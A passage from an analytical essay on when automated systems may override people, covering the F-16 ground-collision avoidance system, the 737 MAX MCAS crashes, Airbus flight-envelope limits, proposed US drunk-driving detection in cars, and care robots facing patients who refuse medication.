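The first requirement is that the system must never make the pilot less safe. If it can't verify which way up the aircraft is, it turns itself off, because a pull-up flown upside down would drive the aircraft into the ground. The second is that it must not interfere with the pilot unless a collision is imminent. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, says the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions." The third requirement applies only when the first two are met, so the system does nothing if it can't confirm that they are.

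Asimov's laws have the opposite order, putting the duty to prevent harm above the duty to obey. The FAA project reverses it mainly because pilots turn off a system that keeps interfering with them, and then it protects nobody. For example, a design that could prevent all of 100 crashes would prevent only 50 if it annoyed half the pilots into switching it off, assuming the crashes are spread evenly among the pilots. A design that could prevent only 90 would prevent all 90 if every pilot left it on. Unneeded pull-ups are also dangerous because they can distract or disorient the pilot.

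A fighter pilot firing at a target on the ground has to dive towards it, and an unwanted pull-up would spoil the attack. The US Navy and Marine Corps have tested a similar system for older F/A-18 Hornets (Briggs, 2026, *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*). They spent 16 of the 64 test flights looking for false warnings and recoveries over flat desert and mountains. The commander of one test squadron said they had to be "absolutely certain it would not interfere with a mission."

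This ranking determines what the system does when it is unclear whether the pilot's life is in danger. It does not mean that the mission is worth more than his life. The system could fail to act when the danger is real, but so far that risk seems small. The FAA project reports no crashes of this kind among F-16s in the more than eight years after they got the system.

The first argument for the ranking depends on pilots being able to turn Auto-GCAS off. If they couldn't, the system would still prevent crashes however much it annoyed them, so its designers could ignore the annoyance. A manufacturer has less reason to keep needless interventions rare when users can't switch its product off.

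### How 1.5 seconds became the threshold

A nuisance activation is an intervention that the pilot didn't need or that came earlier than needed. To prevent them, the engineers had to know how long pilots wait before recovering on their own. Test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that these flights produced a threshold of 1.5 seconds.

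The 1.5 seconds are the time left until the last moment at which the aircraft's hardest pull-up would still clear the ground, not the time left before impact. Lyons and colleagues call this interval the nuisance budget. Earlier designers had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide to urgency. An F-16 flying level at 300 metres over a plain is in no danger, while one in a steep dive at the same height may already be too low to recover.

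Lyons and colleagues found that pilots accept an automatic recovery if it is both timely and aggressive. The two conditions are connected because a gentle pull-up needs more room, so the system would have to begin it earlier, when an alert pilot would still consider it unnecessary.

Because Auto-GCAS acts so late, it also doesn't have to diagnose the pilot's state of mind, which was the weak point of the robot that tries to detect strong emotion behind a command. The test pilots said that the system does not act sooner than they would themselves, so a pilot who hasn't pulled up with 1.5 seconds left is very probably unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. The system can't distinguish these cases, but the same manoeuvre helps in all of them.

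An earlier recovery would leave an unconscious pilot more room to spare without interfering with his flying. The system recovers late because it does not distinguish him from a pilot who is awake and about to pull up. The Hornet system distinguishes between them by giving visual and audible warnings first and taking over only if the pilot does not respond.

### What test pilots thought of it

Koltai and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS. When asked for the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, 64% chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human. The researchers had expected such self-reliant people to dislike a system that took the controls away. The pilots with the least exposure to the system chose the lowest levels. Eleven of the 15 also drew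 a graph of how their trust had changed. They tended to start with less trust than the system's abilities warranted and end with only slightly too little.

These results are encouraging, but the pilots had worked on the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their answers too positive. One co-author, Mark Skoog of NASA, had also worked on testing the technology.

Ordinary pilots also seem to have changed their minds. In *Software Saves Lives* by Cremedas (2022), an engineer at the Air Force Safety Center recalls that pilots used to say they didn't want a computer flying their aircraft. Later, pilots told him about friends who would probably be alive if they had had the system, and asked when they would get it themselves.

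Test pilots disagreed about how much warning the system should give. When it detects a possible collision, two arrowheads, called chevrons, can appear at the sides of the pilot's head-up display. They move towards each other and meet when the system pulls the aircraft up. A pilot who sees them closing can recover before the system does, but he can also use them to judge how low he can go. Pilots who test systems during development mostly wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who test them for operational use mostly wanted them on.

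The worry about low flying has some basis. Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change the way pilots fly, and one said he had flown lower more comfortably with it. A test director quoted in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights* warned that a pilot "cannot use Auto GCAS as a crutch" and should fly as if it weren't there. That advice is hard to follow for a pilot who knows the system is on board. If pilots take more risks because they expect to be rescued, the system will save fewer lives than its record of rescues suggests.

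Others were too confident to think they needed it. Several pilots said that Auto-GCAS would be good for their colleagues but didn't mention their own safety. Some people in the Air Force believed that crashes into the ground weed out weak pilots. If pilots had had to ask for the system, some of those who later needed it would probably not have asked. The Air Force instead installs it for everyone and lets pilots switch it off, so a pilot has to decide to go without protection.

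### Whether the pilot may overrule a recovery

Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so the team testing an early version on an experimental F-16 let them override the recovery at any time by moving the stick. The team later changed its mind. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Skoog's explanation that even a slight input in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below the minimum height it was supposed to keep. In hard pull-ups, overriding the recovery for 0.3 seconds made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude.

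The designers therefore prevented the pilot from rolling or yawing (turning the nose sideways) during a recovery. He can still pull up harder, as the Arizona student did when he regained consciousness, up to the angle at which the wings would begin to lose lift. He can also end the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds (about 85 newtons) of force.

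This is better than either total control or none. A disoriented pilot who nudges the stick the wrong way is making the mistake the system exists to correct, not deciding to overrule the computer. The paddle is much harder to press by accident, so pressing it is better evidence of a decision. The force threshold is less reliable, because a pilot who believes he is climbing too steeply might push that hard in a panic. The Air Force accepts this risk so that the pilot keeps final authority.

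### How many pilots it has saved

Published counts of aircraft saved differ, partly because they cover different aircraft and dates. In November 2022, Cremedas reported the Air Force Safety Center's count of 11 F-16s and three F-22s, with 15 people saved. The Aviationist attributes a count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s for the same year to the Air Force. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

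The most recent figures come from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. On 2 December 2026, the head of its Israeli division said that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install the system on its own F-16s. Lockheed Martin's website has listed the same numbers for years, so they are best read as a minimum.

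Counting rescues also requires judging what would have happened without the system. The Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents as rescues, but Lockheed Martin considers only one of them definite. The cases are clearest when the pilot was unconscious. Two F-16 pilots passed out over Nevada in January and July 2020 and, according to Popular Science, would almost certainly have died without the system.

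The US Navy is also preparing to install automatic ground collision avoidance on its newer F/A-18s. It told Congress that the technology could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025).

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. If the nose rises too far, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) becomes too steep and the wings lose lift, which is called a stall. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter the engines' effect. When the angle of attack seemed too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface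 at the tail.

The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of its body, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could bring it back up with switches on the control column, but this also reset MCAS. If the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed again. A single broken sensor could therefore force the pilots to keep correcting MCAS for the rest of the flight.

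This happened on a Lion Air flight from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October 2018, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). A mechanic had just fitted a refurbished sensor. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told the crew to turn off the electric power to the stabiliser with two cutout switches. They landed safely. The captain recorded several of the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

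The next day, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while several alarms sounded. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

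Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. It had removed references to the system from their manuals and training and rejected an indicator light for it. An alert meant to show that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. The Lion Air crew, who had never heard of the system, therefore had to identify it from its effects while the aircraft kept diving.

Boeing's safety case assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond to an unwanted push within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing kept the assumption for MCAS. Auto-GCAS also depended on a figure, in seconds, for how pilots behave, but its engineers measured that figure and built the system around it.

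Some commentators put much of the blame on the airlines and their pilots. The Democratic majority's staff, who wrote the committee's report, acknowledged allegations of poor maintenance at both airlines. But they also pointed out that each Lion Air pilot had flown earlier and current 737s for more than 4,000 hours, and the Ethiopian captain for more than 5,500. Only the Ethiopian first officer, with 207 hours, was inexperienced.

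The flight from Denpasar is the critics' best evidence, since it shows that a crew could stop MCAS with the equipment on board, but it also counts against them because it took a third pilot to identify the remedy. Boeing had told airlines about MCAS by the time of the Ethiopian flight, and the crew used the cutout switches. But the switches also disabled the electric trim the crew needed to undo what MCAS had already done, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser wheel by hand. They appear to have switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

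### Hard and soft limits

Auto-GCAS and MCAS intervene at particular moments, but many modern airliners limit what the pilot can do throughout the flight. In these aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers can therefore block movements that would stall or overstrain the aircraft.

Airbus mostly uses hard limits, which the pilot can't exceed however far he moves the stick. It introduced a full set with the A320 in 1988, covering the angle of attack, speed, how steeply the aircraft climbs, dives or banks, and the load on its structure. Boeing uses soft limits on its 777 and 787. The controls become heavier as the pilot approaches a limit, but he can go past it if he pushes or pulls hard enough.

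The case for hard limits is strongest when a pilot has to react at once. If a hillside appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back and let the computers find the steepest climb that the wings can sustain. He doesn't have to feel for the edge of a stall while trying to avoid the hill. The limits also protect him and his passengers, who have no say in how he flies, if he panics.

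Defenders of soft limits reply that the engineers who set a limit can't foresee every emergency. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost control over the Pacific and fell about 30,000 feet. They pulled out at around 5 g, twice the load that an Airbus's computers would normally allow. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed safely. Advocates of hard limits would answer that such limits might well have prevented the dive. Both could be right, since they disagree about whether emergencies in which a pilot needs to exceed the limit are more common than those in which a pilot would exceed it by mistake.

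Airbus's statistics don't settle this. The company says accidents involving loss of control in flight are 89% less frequent on the latest generation of airliners with such protections. But it counts the Boeing 777 and 787 among these, so it seems to be comparing aircraft that have some kind of limit with older aircraft that have none. Newer aircraft also have better displays, warnings and engines, which could account for part of the improvement.

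Hard limits have also failed. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off the coast of Western Australia when one of the three units that supply air data to its flight computers began to send brief bursts of false readings, including a very high angle of attack. The computers were designed to filter out such errors by comparing the units, but Australian investigators found that the filter failed when two bursts came about 1.2 seconds apart. The computers reacted to a stall that wasn't happening and pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on his stick, at first without effect. The computers pushed the nose down again less than three minutes later.

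At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously, mostly because they were not wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling. The crew landed at a nearby airfield and nobody died. The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours for this aircraft type and its sister model. Airbus changed the software.

A soft limit would have let the captain resist the computers sooner, but it would probably not have prevented most of the injuries, because the first people hit the ceiling before any pilot could have reacted. The more important lesson is that redundancy can keep a protection available without making it act correctly. Airbus promises that its protections remain available after any single system failure, and on Flight 72 they did, but they acted on false data.

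IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, wants pilots to be able to instantly override or disengage any automated system that affects the flight path. It also wants them to know at all times what such systems are doing, with clear indications and thorough training. Airbus's hard limits fall short. A crew can disable them by switching off some of the units that feed the computers, but that takes time and knowledge. Auto-GCAS comes much closer. It locks the pilot out of part of the controls, but he can end the recovery with one finger. Given the 0.3-second overrides in the F-16 tests, disengaging should be a separate, deliberate action, but it should still be fast.

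### Why one system rescued and another killed

| | Auto-GCAS on the F-16 | MCAS as first sold | Airbus limits on Flight 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Turns itself off if it can't verify a critical reading | Relied on one sensor | Compared three units, but some false readings got through |
| Disclosure | Pilots know about it, and the chevrons can show that it is about to act | Boeing left it out of pilots' manuals | Pilots knew about the limits, but nobody knew about the flaw |
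| Timing | Acts with 1.5 seconds left, a figure based on flight tests | Acted whenever the angle seemed too high, and relied on pilots to correct errors within four seconds | Acted whenever the angle seemed too high |
| Duration | One recovery, then the pilot has control again | Repeated for as long as the false reading lasted | Always on; the two false dives lasted seconds |
| Power to stop | A switch on the stick, or a firm push | Two cutout switches, for a crew that had identified the problem | No single switch |

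Of the five safeguards, sensing made the largest difference. With a correct reading, MCAS would not have activated on either fatal flight, and the crews would not have needed to know how to stop it. But Flight 72 shows that comparing several sources makes false readings rarer without eliminating them, so the other four safeguards still matter on an aircraft with good sensors.

The direction of a mistake also matters, though the table doesn't show it. If Auto-GCAS intervenes needlessly while the aircraft is upright, it takes the aircraft away from the ground, and the pilot loses some time and perhaps a target. MCAS was designed so that it could only push the nose down, which was especially dangerous soon after take-off, when the aircraft had little height in which to recover. A mistaken nose-down command also injured many people on Flight 72, but at 37,000 feet the crew had plenty of height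 in which to recover. An engineer can therefore accept weaker evidence for an intervention that fails safely than for one that, if mistaken, sends the aircraft towards the ground.

The two systems also differed in whether the people at risk had agreed to them. An F-16 pilot knows that his aircraft may take over, has usually seen videos of the system saving colleagues, and can turn it off before takeoff. The 737 MAX pilots hadn't agreed to MCAS because they didn't know it existed, and their passengers had no way to find out.

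Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. Before the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to stay off if they disagree. It now pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the push is limited so that pilots can counter it by pulling on the control column. Pilots also have to practice handling a false activation in a simulator before they fly the aircraft.

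## Cars that stop an impaired driver

A parked car can stop a drunk driver by not starting, an option that an F-16 taking over from its pilot in flight doesn't have. In 2021 the US Congress passed a law meant to put this ability into new passenger cars. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, also called the HALT Drunk Driving Act, requires the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to write a safety standard for the technology. NHTSA still hasn't issued one, mainly because no available detector is accurate enough, according to its February report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026).

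### What the law requires

The law allows two kinds of detector, or a combination of them. One monitors a person's driving to identify whether they may be impaired. The other detects whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre. Both must be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that they work without anyone in the car having to do anything. A car that detects impairment must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation".

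A car can override an impaired driver in two ways. It can refuse the command to start, in which case the driver can still call a taxi, or it can slow itself down on the road, taking over from someone who is steering it. Congress left the choice between them to the regulator.

Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", which suggests that somebody outside the car could shut the car down. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) replies that the law authorises no remote shutdown, tracking or sharing of drivers' data. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* also denies that the government would control a switch. But a law that doesn't authorise data sharing doesn't necessarily forbid it, and carmakers have already collected and sold driving data without their customers' knowledge. The privacy worry is reasonable, though it would apply equally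 to a system that detected impairment but never stopped the car.

### Five years without a rule

Congress wanted a final rule by 15 November 2024. NHTSA asked the public for information that January and received more than 3,000 comments, but it missed the deadline. The law allows an extension of up to three years, to 15 November 2027. NHTSA's February report gives no date for a rule.

Since 2008, NHTSA and a carmakers' safety group have been developing one sensor that measures alcohol in the driver's breath and another that measures it through the skin. Neither is ready for production cars. NHTSA also needs a test that carmakers can use to find out in advance whether a car will pass. The agency has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person breathing out, but no production car has a passive breath or touch sensor to try it on.

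The other approach uses cameras that watch the driver's face and eyes. According to Consumer Reports, a few makers of these cameras say that their systems can already detect intoxication and that several Japanese models will have the feature. These claims are compatible with NHTSA's pessimism, because a system can detect many drunk drivers and still stop far too many sober ones.

Congress has meanwhile debated whether to keep the law. On 22 January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment by Thomas Massie that would have blocked funding for the law (House Democratic Whip, *H.R. 7148*, 2026). Representatives Roy (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, 2026) and Burlison (*Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri*, 2026) drafted amendments to repeal the section outright.

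Opponents did better in committee. In June, the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 to deny funding for the rule, according to Moran (2026), in *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*. The amendment would still let the transport secretary study the technology. The committee then approved the whole spending bill by 34 to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). A committee vote doesn't change the law, but by 24 October NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule, according to Fix (2026), in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*.

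### The case for overriding the driver

In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver was over the legal alcohol limit, about 30% of all road deaths. In 2024, the number was 11,904. NHTSA estimates that alcohol helps cause 94% of crashes involving such a driver. In a typical year, somewhat more than half of the dead are the drunk drivers. The others are their passengers, people in other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Mill's harm principle therefore allows interference that it would rule out if drunk drivers killed only themselves.

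A drunk driver's decision also deserves less deference than usual, because alcohol impairs the judgement he needs to decide whether he is fit to drive. He may sincerely believe that he is. Driving over the limit is also illegal, so a car that correctly stops him doesn't keep him from anything he had a right to do. All this makes stopping him much easier to defend than refusing the homeowner a beer.

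MADD cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, that the law will save more than 10,000 lives a year when fully implemented. That is over four fifths of the drunk-driving deaths in 2024. Saving that many would require nearly every car on the road to have a system that nearly always worked. Americans keep cars for well over a decade, so the benefit would be much smaller in the first years.

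### How often the car would be wrong

Sober trips far outnumber drunk ones. NHTSA cites annual U.S. estimates of 227 billion driving trips and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving, or about one trip in 1,800. Suppose every car tests its driver once per trip and is right 99.9% of the time, for drunk and sober drivers alike.

| | Car stops the driver | Car lets the driver go |
|---|---|---|
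| Sober trips (about 226.9 billion) | 227 million | 226.6 billion |
| Impaired trips (127 million) | 127 million | 127,000 |

The cars would stop nearly all drunk drivers. But only 127 million of the 354 million stops, about 36%, would be correct, so a driver whose car wouldn't start would probably be sober. Someone who made three trips a day could expect a wrong stop about once a year.

The inputs are rough because the number of impaired episodes is for 2020, an unusual year for driving, while the number of trips comes from a survey for 2022. NHTSA's own estimate is also lower, at "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year with 99.9% accuracy. That counts both the sober drivers stopped and the drunk ones missed, but NHTSA doesn't show its calculation. If there were 30 million wrong stops, about 81% of all stops would be right, which is much better but still leaves nearly one in five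 wrong. NHTSA knows of no technology whose makers claim anything close to 99.9% accuracy.

The errors also wouldn't be spread evenly across drivers. NHTSA is particularly concerned about accuracy near the legal limit, so most of a breath or touch sensor's errors might involve people who had had a drink or two and were just below it. A sensor that couldn't separate the driver's breath from her passengers' might stop a sober woman from driving three drunk friends home. A camera that mistook the signs of an illness for drunkenness would stop the same person again and again.

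Designers can make a detector wrongly stop fewer sober drivers by letting it miss more drunk ones. Suppose a detector misses half of all drunk drivers but wrongly stops only one sober driver in 100,000. It would make about 64 million correct stops and 2.3 million wrong ones, so about 97% of its stops would be right. The designers of Auto-GCAS likewise ranked not interfering above rescue. But when that system fails to step in, the person most at risk is usually the pilot, who could have chosen to leave it on or off. It is less obvious that car designers should put non-interference first, because a drunk driver whom the car fails to stop may kill someone who had no such choice.

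A second test might be a better answer. Tennant (2026) quotes Massie asking supporters of the law, "how will you appeal your roadside conviction?" A driver who knows she is sober does need some way to show it, though "conviction" is too strong, because nobody is fined or charged when a car won't start. The car could let her blow into a breathalyser. If this second test were also 99.9% accurate, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, wrong stops would fall from 227 million to about 227,000, while only about 127,000 more drunk drivers would get through. In practice more would get through, since a sober passenger could blow for the driver unless the car checked who was blowing.

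### What a wrong stop costs

NHTSA estimates that deaths in alcohol-related crashes cost society about $165 billion in 2023. Spread over 227 million wrong stops, that is roughly $730 each. So a system that prevented all of these deaths could be worth having, even with that many errors, if the average wrong stop cost less than $730. Most would probably mean a taxi fare or a missed appointment. The calculation leaves out both the price of the equipment and the benefit of preventing injuries.

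I would not rest much on an average here, however.

A mistaken stop harms a sober driver, and in a few cases the harm would be severe. Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Hageman Fights Law That Mandates Government-Controlled 'Kill Switch' In All Cars* objects that a disabled car could leave people stranded in greater danger. Someone escaping a wildfire or a violent partner may need to drive even after a few drinks. Designers could add an emergency mode that lets the car move but caps its speed and flashes its hazard lights. Drunk drivers would sometimes abuse this mode, but they would be driving slowly and be easy to see.

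Frequent mistakes would also make the system less effective. A privacy specialist at Consumer Reports worries that people who don't trust driver monitoring will avoid cars that have it or try to defeat it. His concern is data collection, but one false activation a year would give people at least as good a reason to do the same.

### Stopping a car that is already moving

If a car detects alcohol before it moves, NHTSA thinks preventing or limiting its movement would likely be effective. But the agency warns that stopping a car in its lane once it is on the road "may lead to significant unintended consequences." A car stopped in a motorway lane at night endangers its occupants and people in vehicles behind it, so the stop could lead to a fatal crash even if the detection was correct.

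A system that detects impairment by looking for swerving has to let the person drive first, so it finds the problem when acting on it is most dangerous. A breath or touch sensor can work while the car is still parked. But a test at the start isn't enough by itself, because someone who drank quickly just before leaving may go over the limit on the way.

Some newer cars can slow down or pull over when the driver stops responding. This is easier to justify than overriding a drunk driver, who is still steering and may resist. The car would need something close to SAE Level 4 automation to find a safe place and stop there without his help, and a car that capable could just as well drive him home. It would be safer for a simpler car to warn the driver and then refuse to restart after the next stop than to brake in traffic. NHTSA is already studying dashboard warnings for impaired drivers.

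### Ignition interlocks

An ignition interlock is a breathalyser connected to a car's ignition. The driver has to blow into it, and the car won't start if the device detects too much alcohol. US states require interlocks for many people convicted of drunk driving, and NHTSA considers them proven to work for this group. According to MADD's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026), they have stopped more than 5.7 million attempts to drive drunk. The number of drunk trips prevented may be lower, since a driver can fail several times in one evening or borrow another car.

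The conviction makes an interlock much easier to justify. Representative Michael Cloud, whom Moran quotes, objects that Section 24220 would fund a system that "treats every law abiding American driver as a suspect." An interlock applies to a driver already found guilty by a court, after a hearing in which he could defend himself.

A larger share of an interlock's stops are also correct, because convicted drivers are more likely to try to drive drunk. If they were drunk in one of every 50 attempts, a test with 99.9% accuracy would be right in about 95% of its stops. Interlocks also avoid the danger of stopping a car in traffic. They require more breath samples during the trip, but a failed sample typically sets off an alarm and goes on the driver's record without cutting the engine. Their great weakness is that they can't prevent a first offence.

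### Speed assistance in the EU

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has needed intelligent speed assistance, which uses cameras, maps or both to work out the speed limit. Carmakers can choose whether the car responds to speeding with a warning sound or vibration, by pushing the accelerator back against the driver's foot, or by reducing engine power. Even when the system reduces power, the driver can override it by pressing the pedal harder. The driver can also switch the system off, though it comes back on the next time the car is started.

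If a car on a motorway misreads a side-road sign and tries to slow to 50 kilometres an hour, the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator. Because the mistake inconveniences the driver so little, the system can be justified without a conviction or 99.9% accuracy. But it does little about people who speed on purpose, since they can override it too. A drunk driver would also press the accelerator, so a car meant to stop him can't give him the same easy override.

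The EU also requires carmakers to make new cars easy to fit with an interlock, but it doesn't require the interlock itself. A court can order one for a convicted driver, a bus company can require them in its fleet, and people who don't trust their own judgement after drinking can have one installed while they are sober.

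## Care robots and patients who refuse

The best reason for letting a car stop a drunk driver is that he endangers other people, whereas a patient who refuses her medicine usually endangers only herself. Suppose a doctor tells a hospital robot to make sure a patient takes her evening tablets, but when the robot brings them, she tells it to take them away.

Programming the robot to obey people doesn't settle what it should do when the doctor and the patient want opposite things. Asimov's Second Law leaves the same gap, and his First Law, which forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction, would have it force the tablets on her if missing them could harm her. Ranking people by seniority would wrongly put the doctor's order first, because his authority to prescribe doesn't let him make a competent adult take the medicine. In England, for example, such a patient may generally refuse treatment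 even if she will die without it. The doctor can order the robot to bring the tablets, explain what they are for and try again later, but he can't authorise it to hold her down.

### The robot nurse experiments

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, studied how people judge a robot in this position. In their story, set in 2035, a doctor orders a nurse to make sure an unwilling patient takes a drug, because the patient might otherwise be in danger. The nurse has information suggesting that the drug isn't strictly necessary. The nurse is a human called Lena in some versions and a robot called Lena-Med in others, and either medicates the patient by force or disobeys the doctor and respects the refusal. Each participant read one version and rated the decision on ten items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane. The researchers combined the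 ratings into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores for more approval.

They report a total of 2,150 people across their four experiments, but the samples they describe add up to slightly fewer. The last two columns of this table give effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation in scores that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

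| Setting | People analysed | What else varied | Force or respect | Whether the effect of force depended on the nurse being a robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library in Espoo, Finland | 135 | Nothing | 7% | 3% |
| Online | 981 | The nurse was competent or incompetent | 3% | 2% |
| Library in Helsinki | 267 | The patient lived or died | 10% | 3% |
| Online | 500 | The doctor was a human or an AI | 17% | 6% |

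In all four experiments, people approved less of forcing the drug on the patient than of respecting the refusal, and they judged force more harshly when a robot used it. Approval of force was 0.97 points lower for the robot than for the human in the first experiment and 0.56 to 0.70 points lower in the next two. Describing the robot as competent didn't remove the difference, and neither did putting an AI doctor in charge. When the nurse respected the refusal, people mostly rated the robot and the human about equally.

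Participants were less consistent about human nurses. If the patient died the next day, they rated a human nurse about the same whether or not she had used force. If she was known for making mistakes, they rated her 0.35 points higher when she followed the doctor's order. People seem surer that a robot shouldn't force medicine on a patient than that a human nurse shouldn't.

Before the experiments, an anthropologist read the version with the forceful robot to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. Most reacted with aversion or fear, and many were so concerned about the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Some thought a human nurse would be worse, because she would know what she was doing, while many said that a patient could at least ask her for her reasons. A 73-year-old woman pointed out that a human nurse could also go back to the doctor and ask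 what he had meant. A robot could do the same, and if it reported that the patient was refusing and might not need the drug, the doctor might well withdraw the order.

These ratings show what people find acceptable in a story, not what a robot ought to do. They also depend partly on luck, since participants approved less of either decision if the patient died the next day, even though the story didn't connect the death with the decision. The researchers varied the nurse, the doctor and the outcome, but not the patient's ability to decide or how badly she needed the drug, which matter most on a real ward. Someone who objects to a robot forcing an unnecessary drug on a patient might feel differently about a vital one such as insulin. The average age of participants was between 29 and 42, and reading about force is very different from having a machine use it on you.

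The same team later asked people about end-of-life decisions. According to AlphaGalileo's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by humans*, this difference in acceptance disappeared when the patient was awake and had asked for euthanasia. This suggests that people object less to a machine carrying out a grave decision than to a machine making one without the patient's input.

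### Pressing and reporting

Robots now in care homes mostly provide games, songs, company, exercise and video calls, according to Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* They are far from forcing medication on patients. When someone refuses, such a robot can ask again or tell a member of staff. Some automatic pill dispensers lock away a missed dose and alert a carer. For now, designers mainly have to decide how strongly a robot may urge a patient and whom it may tell about a refusal.

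Zhong and Schmiedel asked 23 people connected with a nursing home, including residents, staff and relatives, about a robot that would fetch residents for therapy. All the groups agreed that a resident's refusal should be final, but everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade a reluctant resident first. A relative said it "should motivate but not decide." A therapist said staff always try at least twice, but it takes a human to sense when another sentence might help and when it won't. A robot that can't sense this needs a limit on how often it asks, because a resident who gives in after repeated requests may only want the robot to leave.

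Missing a day of therapy usually does little harm, so this agreement may not extend to essential medicine. It still gives a reasonable procedure for the evening tablets: the robot explains what they are for, offers them once more later, and then stops.

### The freedom to take risks

The philosopher Tom Sorell argues in *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to be* (2017) that care robots should often let people put themselves at risk. Many are meant to help older people keep making their own choices, as other competent adults do, and some of those choices are risky. An older woman might reasonably prefer the occasional fall to a life of constant monitoring. If she wants to take a steep walk, the robot shouldn't stop her. Sorell adds that it shouldn't tell anyone else either, as long as she is competent and risks only minor injury.

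His point about informing others is more controversial. If a woman knows that her robot will call her daughter whenever she skips a vitamin tablet, she may take it just to avoid an argument, and the robot would control her choice without touching her. But secrecy can also be dangerous. A doctor who doesn't know that his patient has stopped taking her blood pressure tablets may conclude that the dose is too low and double it.

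The robot could record refusals for the prescriber without telling the family. Even this needs the patient's agreement where possible, since *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) reports that older adults want control over what AI agents share, particularly with healthcare providers. They also want to be able to switch the agents off. At least, before the patient refuses, the robot should tell her who will hear about it.

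Older people largely share Sorell's view. Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) report in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?* on focus groups they held with 122 older people, informal carers and professionals in the Netherlands, Britain and France. The groups discussed Marie, a 78-year-old with leg ulcers, whose robot reminds her to take her antibiotics and encourages her to walk. She ignores its suggestions to walk and has it fetch her drinks, then tells the nurse she is moving around more. One older participant admitted, "I don't always do what they tell me to do," and most thought Marie should stay in control of her life even if she made bad decisions.

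Some participants thought Marie should cooperate because she had presumably agreed to have the robot. Her agreement is a fair reason for her to put up with its reminders, but it doesn't allow the robot to use force, and she can change her mind about the reminders.

The carers made an exception for people with cognitive impairments, and some professionals also wanted to program the robot against the user's wishes for safety. According to Zhong and Schmiedel's summary, Draper and Sorell (2016) found broad support in focus groups from the same project for putting autonomy first except where safety was at risk. However, Bedaf and colleagues recruited only older people without cognitive decline, so they did not consult the people to whom the main exception would apply.

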